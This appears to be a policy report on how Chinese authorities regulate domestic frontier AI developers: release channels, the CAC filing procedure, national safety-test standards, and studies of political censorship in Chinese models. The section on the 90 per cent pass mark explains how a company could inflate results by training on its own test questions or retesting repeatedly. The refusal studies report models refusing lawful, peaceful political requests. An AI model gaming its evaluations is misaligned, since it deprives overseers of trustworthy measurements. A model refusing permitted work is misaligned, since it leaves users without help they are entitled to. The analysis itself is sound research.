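# Chinese state controls over domestic frontier AI developers and their releases

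## The developers, the authorities and the forms a release can take

The Chinese government supervises the country's leading AI developers through several agencies with different powers. A company must file a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launching it in mainland China. Export rules apply to the technology inside a model. Some key staff need permission to travel abroad, and the state can stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a developer. But the government officially encourages companies to publish their models for anyone to download. How far a Chinese model spreads abroad depends a good deal on the form in which the company releases it, because different rules cover chatbots, downloadable files, engineers and companies.

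A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest Chinese models have between two and three trillion of them. They hold practically everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and retrain it for other purposes. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. With API access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests through a programming interface, so the developer can monitor and filter the traffic and cut off a customer.

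### The developers

China's frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable available, include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax.

DeepSeek relied on the profits of its parent, the quantitative fund High-Flyer, until June 2026, when it took outside money for the first time. According to unnamed insiders in *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, by the technology outlet 机器之心, most investors had to pay into partnerships managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and received no votes. The one exception was a state fund for the AI industry, which invested 1 billion yuan directly and has votes, though its stake is only about 0.3 per cent at the reported valuation. A second round followed. In *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, for the business outlet Yicai, Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports that the company registry shows 31 new partners in another vehicle that Liang controls, including Tencent,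 the battery maker CATL and subsidiaries or affiliates of the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. Liang still runs the company, but it has much more state money than a year ago. The newest model in DeepSeek's release log is V4.1-Flash-1017, dated 17 October 2026. Its weights are open, and Brand and Lambert (2026) feature it in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, their round-up of open models.

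Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. It launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. However, Qwen3.8-Max, from August, was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba had published, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), so the break is smaller than it sounds. Alibaba's announcement promised open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models. The public record does not show whether officials had any part in the decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, and commercial reasons alone could explain it.

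ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, makes Doubao, which along with Qwen is among the most widely used models in China. ByteDance has both closed and open-weight models, according to a July 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. The start-up Z.ai also has both kinds. Its open-weight GLM-5.2 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of their price. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) counts GLM-5.2 among the releases that Beijing did not block.

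Moonshot AI, another start-up, unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the world's strongest open-weight model once the company published the weights. Moonshot did so in early November on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

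MiniMax, which trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, launched its flagship M4 on 3 December through its own coding product and an API. It plans to release the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to complete within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). On the day it published that story, TechNode also reported that Alibaba had opened a small Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

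### Five ways out

A developer can let others use a model in at least five ways, and they differ mainly in where the weights end up.

| Channel | Where the weights are | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic app | On servers the developer controls | Filter answers, swap the model, close the service |
| API access from abroad | On servers the developer controls | The same, and refuse customers by country |
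| Downloadable weights | On the computer of anyone who took a copy | Change the terms for later versions; existing copies keep working |
| Private installation for a foreign customer | On the customer's own servers | Whatever the contract allows, such as ending updates |
| Sale of the technology or the company | With the buyer | Very little; the buyer may also get the code, the staff and the next model |

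Developers often release one model in several of these forms at once. Qwen4-Max is available in Alibaba's consumer app in China and through its API, as 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* noted at the launch. For M4, MiniMax charges customers in China 5 yuan per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and customers abroad 80 US cents, according to Liu (2026), *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. A private installation leaves much less of a public trace, since the two parties to the contract need not publish anything. The usual example of a sale is Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that Meta bought for 2 billion dollars. China's state planner ordered Meta to give it up in April 2026.

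Downloadable weights are hard for any regulator to control because nobody can recall them. Anyone can download them, but Webster notes that the most capable open models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. In practice, companies, universities and governments run these models, and everyone else rents access from one of them. A foreign cloud provider that hosts a Chinese model on its own machines does not need the developer's servers.

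DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 assesses its website and API separately from downloadable weights. According to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, this is because the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers are not included with the weights, and the company has less control over how people use a model once its weights are released. It therefore tests every candidate for open release with those safeguards switched off. More capable models also face stricter conditions. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each area of risk. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or beats that one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. For a model that has reached the global frontier, DeepSeek must document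 evidence of a sufficient safety margin before it may publish the weights. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model through the API without releasing its weights. The policy is a company's promise about its own conduct, and Liu reasonably doubts that such promises are certain to hold when safety conflicts with revenue.

Release channels can operate largely independently of each other, as they did for Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that three days later the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, but still planned to release the full weights by 27 July. It did release them. New customers could not get into Moonshot's own service, but soon afterwards any organisation with enough servers could run the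 same model without Moonshot. A regulation restricting only one channel could have a similar result, although this one required no official order.

If Beijing forbade Moonshot to serve K3 to foreigners through its API, a customer in Germany would lose access to Moonshot's servers but could still run the weights itself or use a cloud provider's copy. If the internet regulator instead closed Moonshot's app in mainland China, the German customer might not notice. K3's weights are already public, so a ban on publishing weights would affect only Moonshot's next model, whose API could stay open worldwide. Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, so a ban on foreign API access would cut off ordinary foreign users completely if it covered every server Alibaba controls.

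### Who controls what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees generative AI services available to the public in mainland China and the content they produce. Providers must complete a filing with the CAC before launch. Because the CAC's focus is on services, a model that a company only sells abroad or only posts as a file raises different regulatory questions from a chatbot offered to the public in mainland China.

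The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) regulates technology exports. It works with the Ministry of Science and Technology on the export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A model's weights, its training method and engineers' know-how can all count as technology under the export rules, whether or not the public in China can use the model.

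Part of the work of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, is to supply what developers need. In 2021 it launched a national network to pool and schedule computing power. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the German research institute MERICS, discusses the project in the context of American limits on chip sales. The NDRC also leads security reviews of foreign investment, and it ordered the Manus deal undone.

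Other bodies oversee travel, namely the police and border authorities under the Ministry of Public Security, and the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-intelligence. An employer can also require its staff to get permission to travel.

In practice, the agencies' responsibilities overlap. In June and early July 2026, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, MOFCOM led a series of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, and NDRC officials attended. They also discussed restricting who may fund AI start-ups and treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as offences under the national security law. A developer has to consider all of these agencies when working out what it may release, and approval from one may not satisfy another.

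### Development and security

Chinese officials have a standard formula for weighing growth against control. The country's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, requires the state to maintain "equal emphasis on development and security", in Webster's translation. Xi Jinping had already declared in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he again paired the two, first calling on countries to encourage open source and openness, then calling on them to strengthen risk awareness and keep AI secure and controllable.

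Webster thinks many foreign listeners were mistaken to conclude that China had committed itself to open weights, partly because the phrase about open source goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed. Those listeners had heard only the first half of the formula. The second half is hard to translate because Mandarin generally uses one word for both "security" and "safety". An official who uses it may have in mind a cyberattack, political content, a leak of technology to a rival or an AI system that escapes control.

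The formula does not settle particular cases, because agencies can cite development to support publishing a model or security to support holding it back, with equal authority. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided where the balance lies, but infers that officials must not have seen the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since the state could certainly have stopped those releases. That inference seems right but incomplete. According to two of Reuters' sources, the meetings under MOFCOM covered open models as well as closed ones, and Moonshot published K3 while that question was still unresolved. Some releases that appear to have been approved may therefore have gone ahead only because officials had not yet made a decision.

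### Law, drafts, instructions and rumours

Claims about Chinese AI policy rest on evidence of very uneven strength, and English-language coverage often runs the kinds together.

Binding law is the firmest form of state control because it has a published text, an issuing agency and an effective date. The 2023 regulation on generative AI is an example. Even so, the text sets out only what officials may demand, not how often or how strictly they demand it.

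A draft shows what an agency intends, but the agency may change it before adopting it. In the summer of 2023 the CAC partly relaxed the requirements it had planned for generative AI developers, probably, MERICS suggests, to support domestic companies at a time of geopolitical strain. The most important draft at the end of 2026 is MOFCOM's October proposal to bring frontier models under export control. Brand and Lambert find the alarm about it overblown, and stress that it is not yet law and that it foresees automatic approval for open-source technology. However, part of the scheme already binds companies, because an interim duty to register transfers of the proposed technologies has applied since 16 October. Experts' ideas are further from law than any draft. At a roundtable in May 2026, legal scholars proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced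 technology, and a ban on public release, or restriction to domestic use, for the most sensitive frontier models. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary, which gives the proposal some standing but no legal force.

Officials can also give instructions informally, by summoning a company or telephoning to say what the ministry would prefer. A developer that depends on the state for licences and computing power has strong reasons to comply, and such instructions may matter more than regulations. Because they leave no public text, outsiders who learn of them usually do so from anonymous sources.

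Three anonymous sources told Reuters that the meetings about overseas access had taken place. Two said the talks covered open as well as closed models, and one provided the part about the national security law. None could say when restrictions would come into force, or whether they would, and neither the ministries nor the three named companies answered Reuters' questions. The report is good evidence that officials were considering limits in the summer of 2026, but not that they had imposed any.

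Information about DeepSeek's ownership also comes from both registry records and press reports. The registry lists the 31 new partners and Liang's 99 per cent stake in the firm that manages their partnership. Press reports put the second round at about 105.5 billion yuan and the share of state capital in it at 27 per cent. The company had confirmed neither the amount nor the details of the investment when Liu wrote in November.

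## Filing and security assessment before a public launch

The generative AI filing is better documented publicly than any other Chinese control on AI developers. The regulation and tests are public, Guangzhou has a public guide to the procedure, and the CAC regularly announces how many services have completed it. But outsiders cannot see how officials judge a particular model, and it is debatable whether "filing" is the right word for something a company needs before it can launch.

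### The services that need a filing

The CAC and six other departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. AGORA, an online archive of AI law, has an English translation (2023). Under Article 2, the measures apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

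An API for mainland developers can fall under the rules just as a chatbot does, because Article 22 counts an organisation as a provider even if it offers its model only through a programmable interface. It is less clear whether the rules cover an API offered only to businesses, because the Measures don't define "the public". The rules also cover foreign services. If one breaks them, Article 20 requires the CAC to have the relevant bodies take technical measures against it, presumably by blocking it.

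Article 2 also excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the mainland public. A bank can therefore run a model for its own staff, and a lab can train a model of any size, without a filing. The Measures also do not cover models sold only to customers abroad.

Article 17 adds two duties for those remaining services that have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the April 2023 draft had required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The Library describes the final duty as an application to the CAC too, but the Chinese text set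 out in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) uses a verb that means "carry out", so the rule as written has the company assess itself.

The Measures do not define the phrase about public opinion either, and in practice the category seems wide. In November 2025 a virtual assistant from Mercedes-Benz completed the full national procedure, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Since a carmaker's assistant is unlikely to be used to mobilise society, either officials read the phrase broadly or companies file to be on the safe side.

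### From application to filing number

Chinese companies deal with two procedures that have similar names. The older one is the algorithm filing, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces to the recommendation rules of March 2022 and the synthetic media rules of January 2023. The generative AI filing, which officials often call the large-model filing, came with the Interim Measures and requires much more.

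*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), explains both algorithm filing and large-model filing. For the algorithm filing, a company first enters its own details in a national online system. After officials accept them, it describes the algorithm and the products that use it. It also uploads a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a summary for publication. The summary covers the algorithm's basic principles, operation, uses and purpose.

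The large-model filing begins at the provincial office of the CAC, which gives the company a form. The company then assesses its own model and compiles the security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for the people who label training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It must also explain how the algorithm works, describe its training data, and provide API details and test accounts.

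Provincial officials read the documents and run their own technical test. If the result does not satisfy them, the company revises its paperwork or adjusts the model based on their feedback, then resubmits the application. Once they are satisfied, the province forwards the application to the central CAC, which reviews the documents and conducts another technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to begin a new filing. If it passes, it receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to a public list on its website.

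Filing is laborious enough that a small body of guidance has been written for applicants. One part of 崔 and 范's handbook, *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, covers the liability of companies that fail to file and the mistakes that applicants commonly make.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for officials to complete a filing. The best available figure comes from Beijing's city government, which said at a press conference in February 2026 that it had cut the average filing time from four months to two by guiding applicants one to one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city competes for AI companies, so it has an incentive to appear quick, and the average doesn't show how long a difficult case takes. Even two months is long in this industry. Only about three months separated Moonshot's Kimi K3 from K3.1 Pro, so a new two-month filing for each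 version would take up most of the interval.

It is unclear whether each new version of a model needs a new decision from the CAC. Article 17 provides for changes to an existing filing, and the current national standard asks companies to repeat their in-house assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded only one changed filing, although DeepSeek and Moonshot both released new versions in October. Those versions may have been listed as new services, or most updates may not need a new decision.

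### Local registration and the official counts

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can often follow a shorter process. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), makes local offices responsible for registering products that directly call an already filed model, through an API or by other means. According to 广州市工业和信息化局, such a company need not submit a security assessment report, though it must still supply keywords, test questions and test accounts. It receives a launch number instead of a filing number. Every product must show which model it uses and the number that goes with it, either in a prominent place or on its details page.

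It is not always obvious which of the two routes applies. The Mercedes-Benz assistant relies on Skylark, a model from ByteDance's Douyin, but went through the full filing. Mercedes may have modified the model, in which case its product would no longer call a filed model "directly".

The table's end-of-2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 totals are those figures minus the 2025 additions. The August figures come from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

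| Date | Full filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC added 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it added in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, rising by 520 over the same ten months, compared with 330 in all of 2025. In September and October, new registrations outnumbered new filings by 224 to 133. A growing share of new products on the Chinese market seems to consist of applications built on models that have already passed the filing process.

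These are counts of services, and one developer can have several, so 1,245 is far higher than the number of Chinese frontier models. The notices also count only successful applications, and nobody can calculate a pass rate without knowing how many others officials rejected or companies abandoned.

### What the tests measure

China's cybersecurity standards committee published the first detailed test regime, TC260-003, in February 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated both under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the first in 2024 and the second in 2026. Among frontier developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai) helped draft the first standard, DeepSeek the second, and Alibaba's cloud company both.

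GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which is not mandatory in itself, but an applicant would be unwise to ignore it. Under TC260-003, companies were to submit an assessment report based on its methods when they filed, and the new standard's introduction lists support for filing and registration among its purposes.

Both documents use the same list of 31 risks. Eight concern what the standards call socialist core values, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as theft of trade secrets, and seven involve other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services with stricter needs, such as medical information. The list does not mention help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

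Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, the company must sample it, and may not collect from it if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters all the data and checks the result, by hand on at least 4,000 items and with software on at least a tenth of the data. The pass mark is 96 per cent for the manual check and 98 per cent for the software check, probably because keyword lists and classifiers miss problems a human reader would notice.

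To test the model's answers, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130, and the company can distribute the remaining questions as it likes. A second bank, of at least 500 questions, tests whether the model refuses questions it should refuse. A third, also of at least 500, tests whether it answers acceptable questions on subjects that a cautious developer might block entirely, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and beliefs. The company should refresh all three banks every month.

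| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark in both documents | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | A separate sample for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | A separate sample for each type of data |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | None |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | One check in place of separate keyword and classifier checks |
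| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | None |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | None |

The 2025 standard kept the pass marks from TC260-003 but gave most of them less formal weight by moving them from the main text to an annex "for reference". The annex contains the refusal rates, the sizes of the question banks and the other sampling rules. Only the 90 per cent rule for answers and the 5 per cent limit for data sources remain in the main text. The main text still requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but it gives no percentage for this.

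GB/T 45654-2025 also dropped several clauses of TC260-003. TC260-003 required anyone building a service on a third party's foundation model to choose one that had been through the filing. It called for companies to assess whether their supply of chips was secure, and to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception and self-replication. It also prescribed action, such as suspending the service, against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. GB/T 45654-2025 keeps only a looser version of this last rule, under which the company sets its own limits and announces them. It adds regular inspections of models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on a user's own device.

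The format of the assessment results also differs. Under TC260-003, a company could report that it had only "partially met" the requirements if it explained the shortfall, and at least three responsible managers had to sign an in-house report. Under the 2025 annex, the assessor marks each item as compliant or non-compliant, and a few items are optional. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

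The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the bare model, because both documents define model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing. It allows one answer in ten to contain subversion, discrimination or another listed risk. A commercial chatbot has additional filters that can catch much of this content, so a score of 90 per cent is not an estimate of what users see.

### How much luck a 90 per cent pass mark allows

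Suppose a model's true rate of acceptable answers is 88 per cent and a tester asks it 1,000 independently drawn questions. The expected number of acceptable answers is 1,000 × 0.88 = 880. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically falls from 880, is √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) = √105.6, or about 10.3.

The model needs at least 900 acceptable answers to pass. If its true rate is 88 per cent, the expected number is 880, with a standard deviation of 10.3, and the exact binomial calculation gives a 2.7 per cent chance of passing.

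By the same calculation, a model at exactly 90 per cent has a slightly better than even chance of passing, and a model at 92 per cent passes about 99 times in 100. A sample of 1,000 is large enough. The refusal test is noisier because it requires only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93 per cent of the questions it should, also two points below the 95 per cent mark, would pass about one time in ten.

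The bigger weakness is that the company writes the questions. It may also train on them, since the 2025 standard suggests using a bank of test questions to optimise the model and then testing it again. A model could score 95 per cent on its maker's bank and much less on new questions. A company could also run the test repeatedly and report the best result. The 88 per cent model, with a 2.7 per cent chance of passing each time, would have about a one in four chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The value of the self-assessment therefore depends on whether anyone else tests the model with their own questions.

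### Officials' own tests

Officials are also supposed to test models themselves. Guangzhou's Industry and Information Technology Bureau (广州市工业和信息化局) tells applicants to supply two kinds of test account, one with the company's moderation rules switched on and one without. The first gives officials the answers the public would get, while the second lets them question something close to the bare model, which is what the 90 per cent rule is about. Comparing the two would show how much of a product's good behaviour depends on its filters.

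The guide places this test in the provincial review, which is followed by a technical review by the central CAC. Officials have not made public how many questions they ask, who writes them or what score they accept. They may well use the national standard, whose stated scope includes serving as a reference for oversight departments, but they are free to demand more than its thresholds require. Because the province's feedback decides what an applicant has to change, much of the pressure on a model probably comes at this stage. Researchers have measured the possible effects of this pressure by comparing what Chinese and foreign models refuse to answer.

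### Filing or licence

Chinese administrative law distinguishes filing something with an agency from obtaining the agency's permission. If the wording of the Interim Measures is decisive, the generative AI procedure is a filing. Article 17 uses that term, and Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain an administrative permit where laws or administrative regulations, which rank above the Measures, call for one.

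The timing in the older rules is also consistent with filing being a record rather than a request for permission, because a provider can file after its service has started. Article 17 refers to the regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gives a provider ten working days after its service starts to file its algorithm, according to the clause quoted by the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau (广州市工业和信息化局).

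The large-model filing sounds more like approval than notification, both in how officials describe it and in how it works. The Guangzhou guide calls it a filing for going online and uses the ordinary Chinese term for examination and approval for the provincial stage. The Beijing Municipal Government announced that the Mercedes-Benz assistant had passed review by several national authorities and was the first foreign company's model "approved for operation" in the city. The procedure has two rounds of review, and a company that fails has to start again.

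The behaviour of app stores is weaker evidence. 解 and 赵 recount that on 31 July 2023 the operator of a leading store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT because they lacked the licences needed in China. But this was two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, and the operator's message mentioned a licence from the industry ministry, which is separate from the CAC's filing. The removals do suggest that a distributor may enforce what it believes is a permit requirement without waiting for an order.

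For a public chatbot, the filing is in practice a licence. But because it is officially a filing, the Measures give applicants neither the published grounds for refusal nor the decision deadline that a permit system would normally include. It covers only the launch of a service in mainland China. If a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 provides for a warning or an order to correct the problem, then suspension of the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

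### New kinds of service in 2025 and 2026

Officials have applied the filing requirement to new products, such as models that run on phones, without changing the text of the Interim Measures. The 2025 standard requires a phone-based service to be activated through an official channel at first use, check its output with tools such as keyword lists, keep safety logs, and update its keywords when the phone goes online. The CAC announced filings for seven such services in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm 植德律师事务所, and it added three more in September and October. A filing can also be specific to a type of device. Apple's AI service completed one in November for use on tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

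In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued a separate regulation for services that imitate a human personality. It imposes security duties from deployment to the end of the service and bans passing users' interaction data to third parties, as GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026) reports. The regulation came into force in July, and the filing figures for September and October include one such service.

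解 and colleagues consider the Chinese system of AI regulation basically complete with this addition, though the state may still add a higher-ranking law. 植德律师事务所 notes that in July 2026 the NDRC called for faster work on a general AI law. Such a law could create a true permit for generative AI, since Article 23 leaves permits to legislation of that rank.

### Weights without a service

If a lab in Hangzhou trains a model, uploads the weights to Hugging Face and offers no app or API in mainland China, it does not need a filing on the plainest reading of the Interim Measures. The lab has developed generative AI, but it generates no content for anyone, because people who download the weights run the model on their own machines. The exclusion in Article 2 therefore covers the lab, and Article 17 applies only to those who provide services. The lab also does not have a provider's duty under Article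 19 to explain its training data to inspectors.

This is an inference from the text, and there are at least two ways to dispute it. First, Article 22 defines a provider as someone who offers a service through programmable interfaces "and other means", which an ambitious official might stretch to cover a download page, especially one on a mainland website. Second, the phone filings show that a model can run on the user's own device and still count as a service. But in that case a company activates the product, updates it and collects its logs. A lab that posts a file has no continuing relationship with the people who download it, and could not meet the standard's rules for devices.

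The rules on synthetic media give officials another possible way to require a filing from a lab. According to 解 and colleagues, technical supporters as well as service providers must file their algorithms if the technology can influence public opinion. A lab that helps a Chinese company build a chatbot from its weights might count as a technical supporter. It is much less clear that a lab supports every service whose maker simply downloaded its model. Even if it did, these rules would require only the algorithm filing, the lighter of the two procedures.

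In February 2025 Hangzhou's internet court ruled against a platform that let users create pictures of the fictional character Ultraman with small add-ons to an open image model. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* explains that the court treated the platform as a generative AI service provider under the Interim Measures because it served end users directly, had adapted the open model for particular uses and earned money from the results. None of these reasons applies to a lab that only publishes weights. But the case was about copyright, and the court did not have to decide whether the original developer needed to file.

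The burden of filing therefore falls on whoever offers the model to the public. If a Chinese start-up downloads the Hangzhou lab's weights and opens a public chatbot, the start-up is the provider. Because the model has no filing, the start-up cannot use the shorter local registration and must take the model through the full procedure itself. Under TC260-003, it should not have built on an unfiled model at all. GB/T 45654-2025 no longer contains that clause, so weights from an unfiled developer are now somewhat easier to use in China.

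Most frontier developers run apps or APIs in China, so they have to go through the CAC's procedure anyway. But the procedure covers the service, including keyword lists and filters that are not released with the weights. The Measures do not require a developer to finish a filing before it uploads the weights, or to publish the same version that officials tested.

The proposal from the May 2026 roundtable, which Cheung and Wang (2026) attribute to Chen Bing of Nankai University in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, includes a filing for even the most basic open-source technology. This suggests that Chinese legal scholars think uploading weights does not already require one. In August 2026 Cheung and Wang found that the idea was gaining support but was not yet in legislation.

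Officials may have tolerated the gap because it seems to pose little risk to them at home. Webster points out that people in China go online under identity checks and surveillance, and can reach a large audience only through platforms the state already monitors. A dissident with a private copy of a model would still have to get its output past those controls. This reasoning does not extend to foreign users, whom the Interim Measures were not meant to cover. A lab that sends weights abroad may also need pre-export registration, whether or not it offers a service in China.

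## What the review changes in models, and supervision after launch

Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and when they answer, they more often repeat the government's account. Researchers have measured both differences, but it is harder to show that the CAC's review causes them, because training data and a company's own caution can produce the same answers.

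### Refusals

In the main peer-reviewed study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The DeepSeek figure is the most relevant today because the other three Chinese models date from 2023.

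Pan and Xu counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I do not know", so a model that lacked the information could count as refusing. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, had the same problem. Pan and Xu therefore also checked whether answers conveyed the key facts. DeepSeek's answers conveyed none of them about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

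Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a more controlled design in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, from drafting a critical statement to organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

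| Setting of the request (in English) | Refused by the Chinese models | Refused by the American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

In one pair of requests, Kimi supplied a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

The Chinese models also refused 60 per cent of requests that involved organising other people, compared with 33 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. Even among requests that supported the government, the rates were 54 and 24 per cent. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors removed calls for collective action much more readily than criticism. But the models are less selective than those censors, because they also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising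 anyone.

A broader comparison by Liu and colleagues gave a much weaker result. They matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity, and the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider on the political ones. But 17 of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least that large, and the difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini. An overall refusal rate for "Chinese models" therefore depends heavily on which models the researcher picks, and the comparison between settings is more reliable.

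How the models refuse depends on the language of the question. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23 per cent of their political answers, for example by recommending official channels or hedging heavily, compared with 2 per cent in English. An audit that counts only outright refusals will make a model look more open in Chinese than it is.

### Slanted answers

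The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

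In December 2025, using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that the answers of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Because the questions had changed, these figures do not show that Kimi was more slanted than V3.1.

CAISI has a stake in the findings. A White House plan directs it to look for foreign influence in rival countries' models, and its announcement on DeepSeek quotes the Commerce Secretary on American dominance in AI. But its results point the same way as the academic ones. Their age is a bigger limitation, because CAISI published no censorship results in its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

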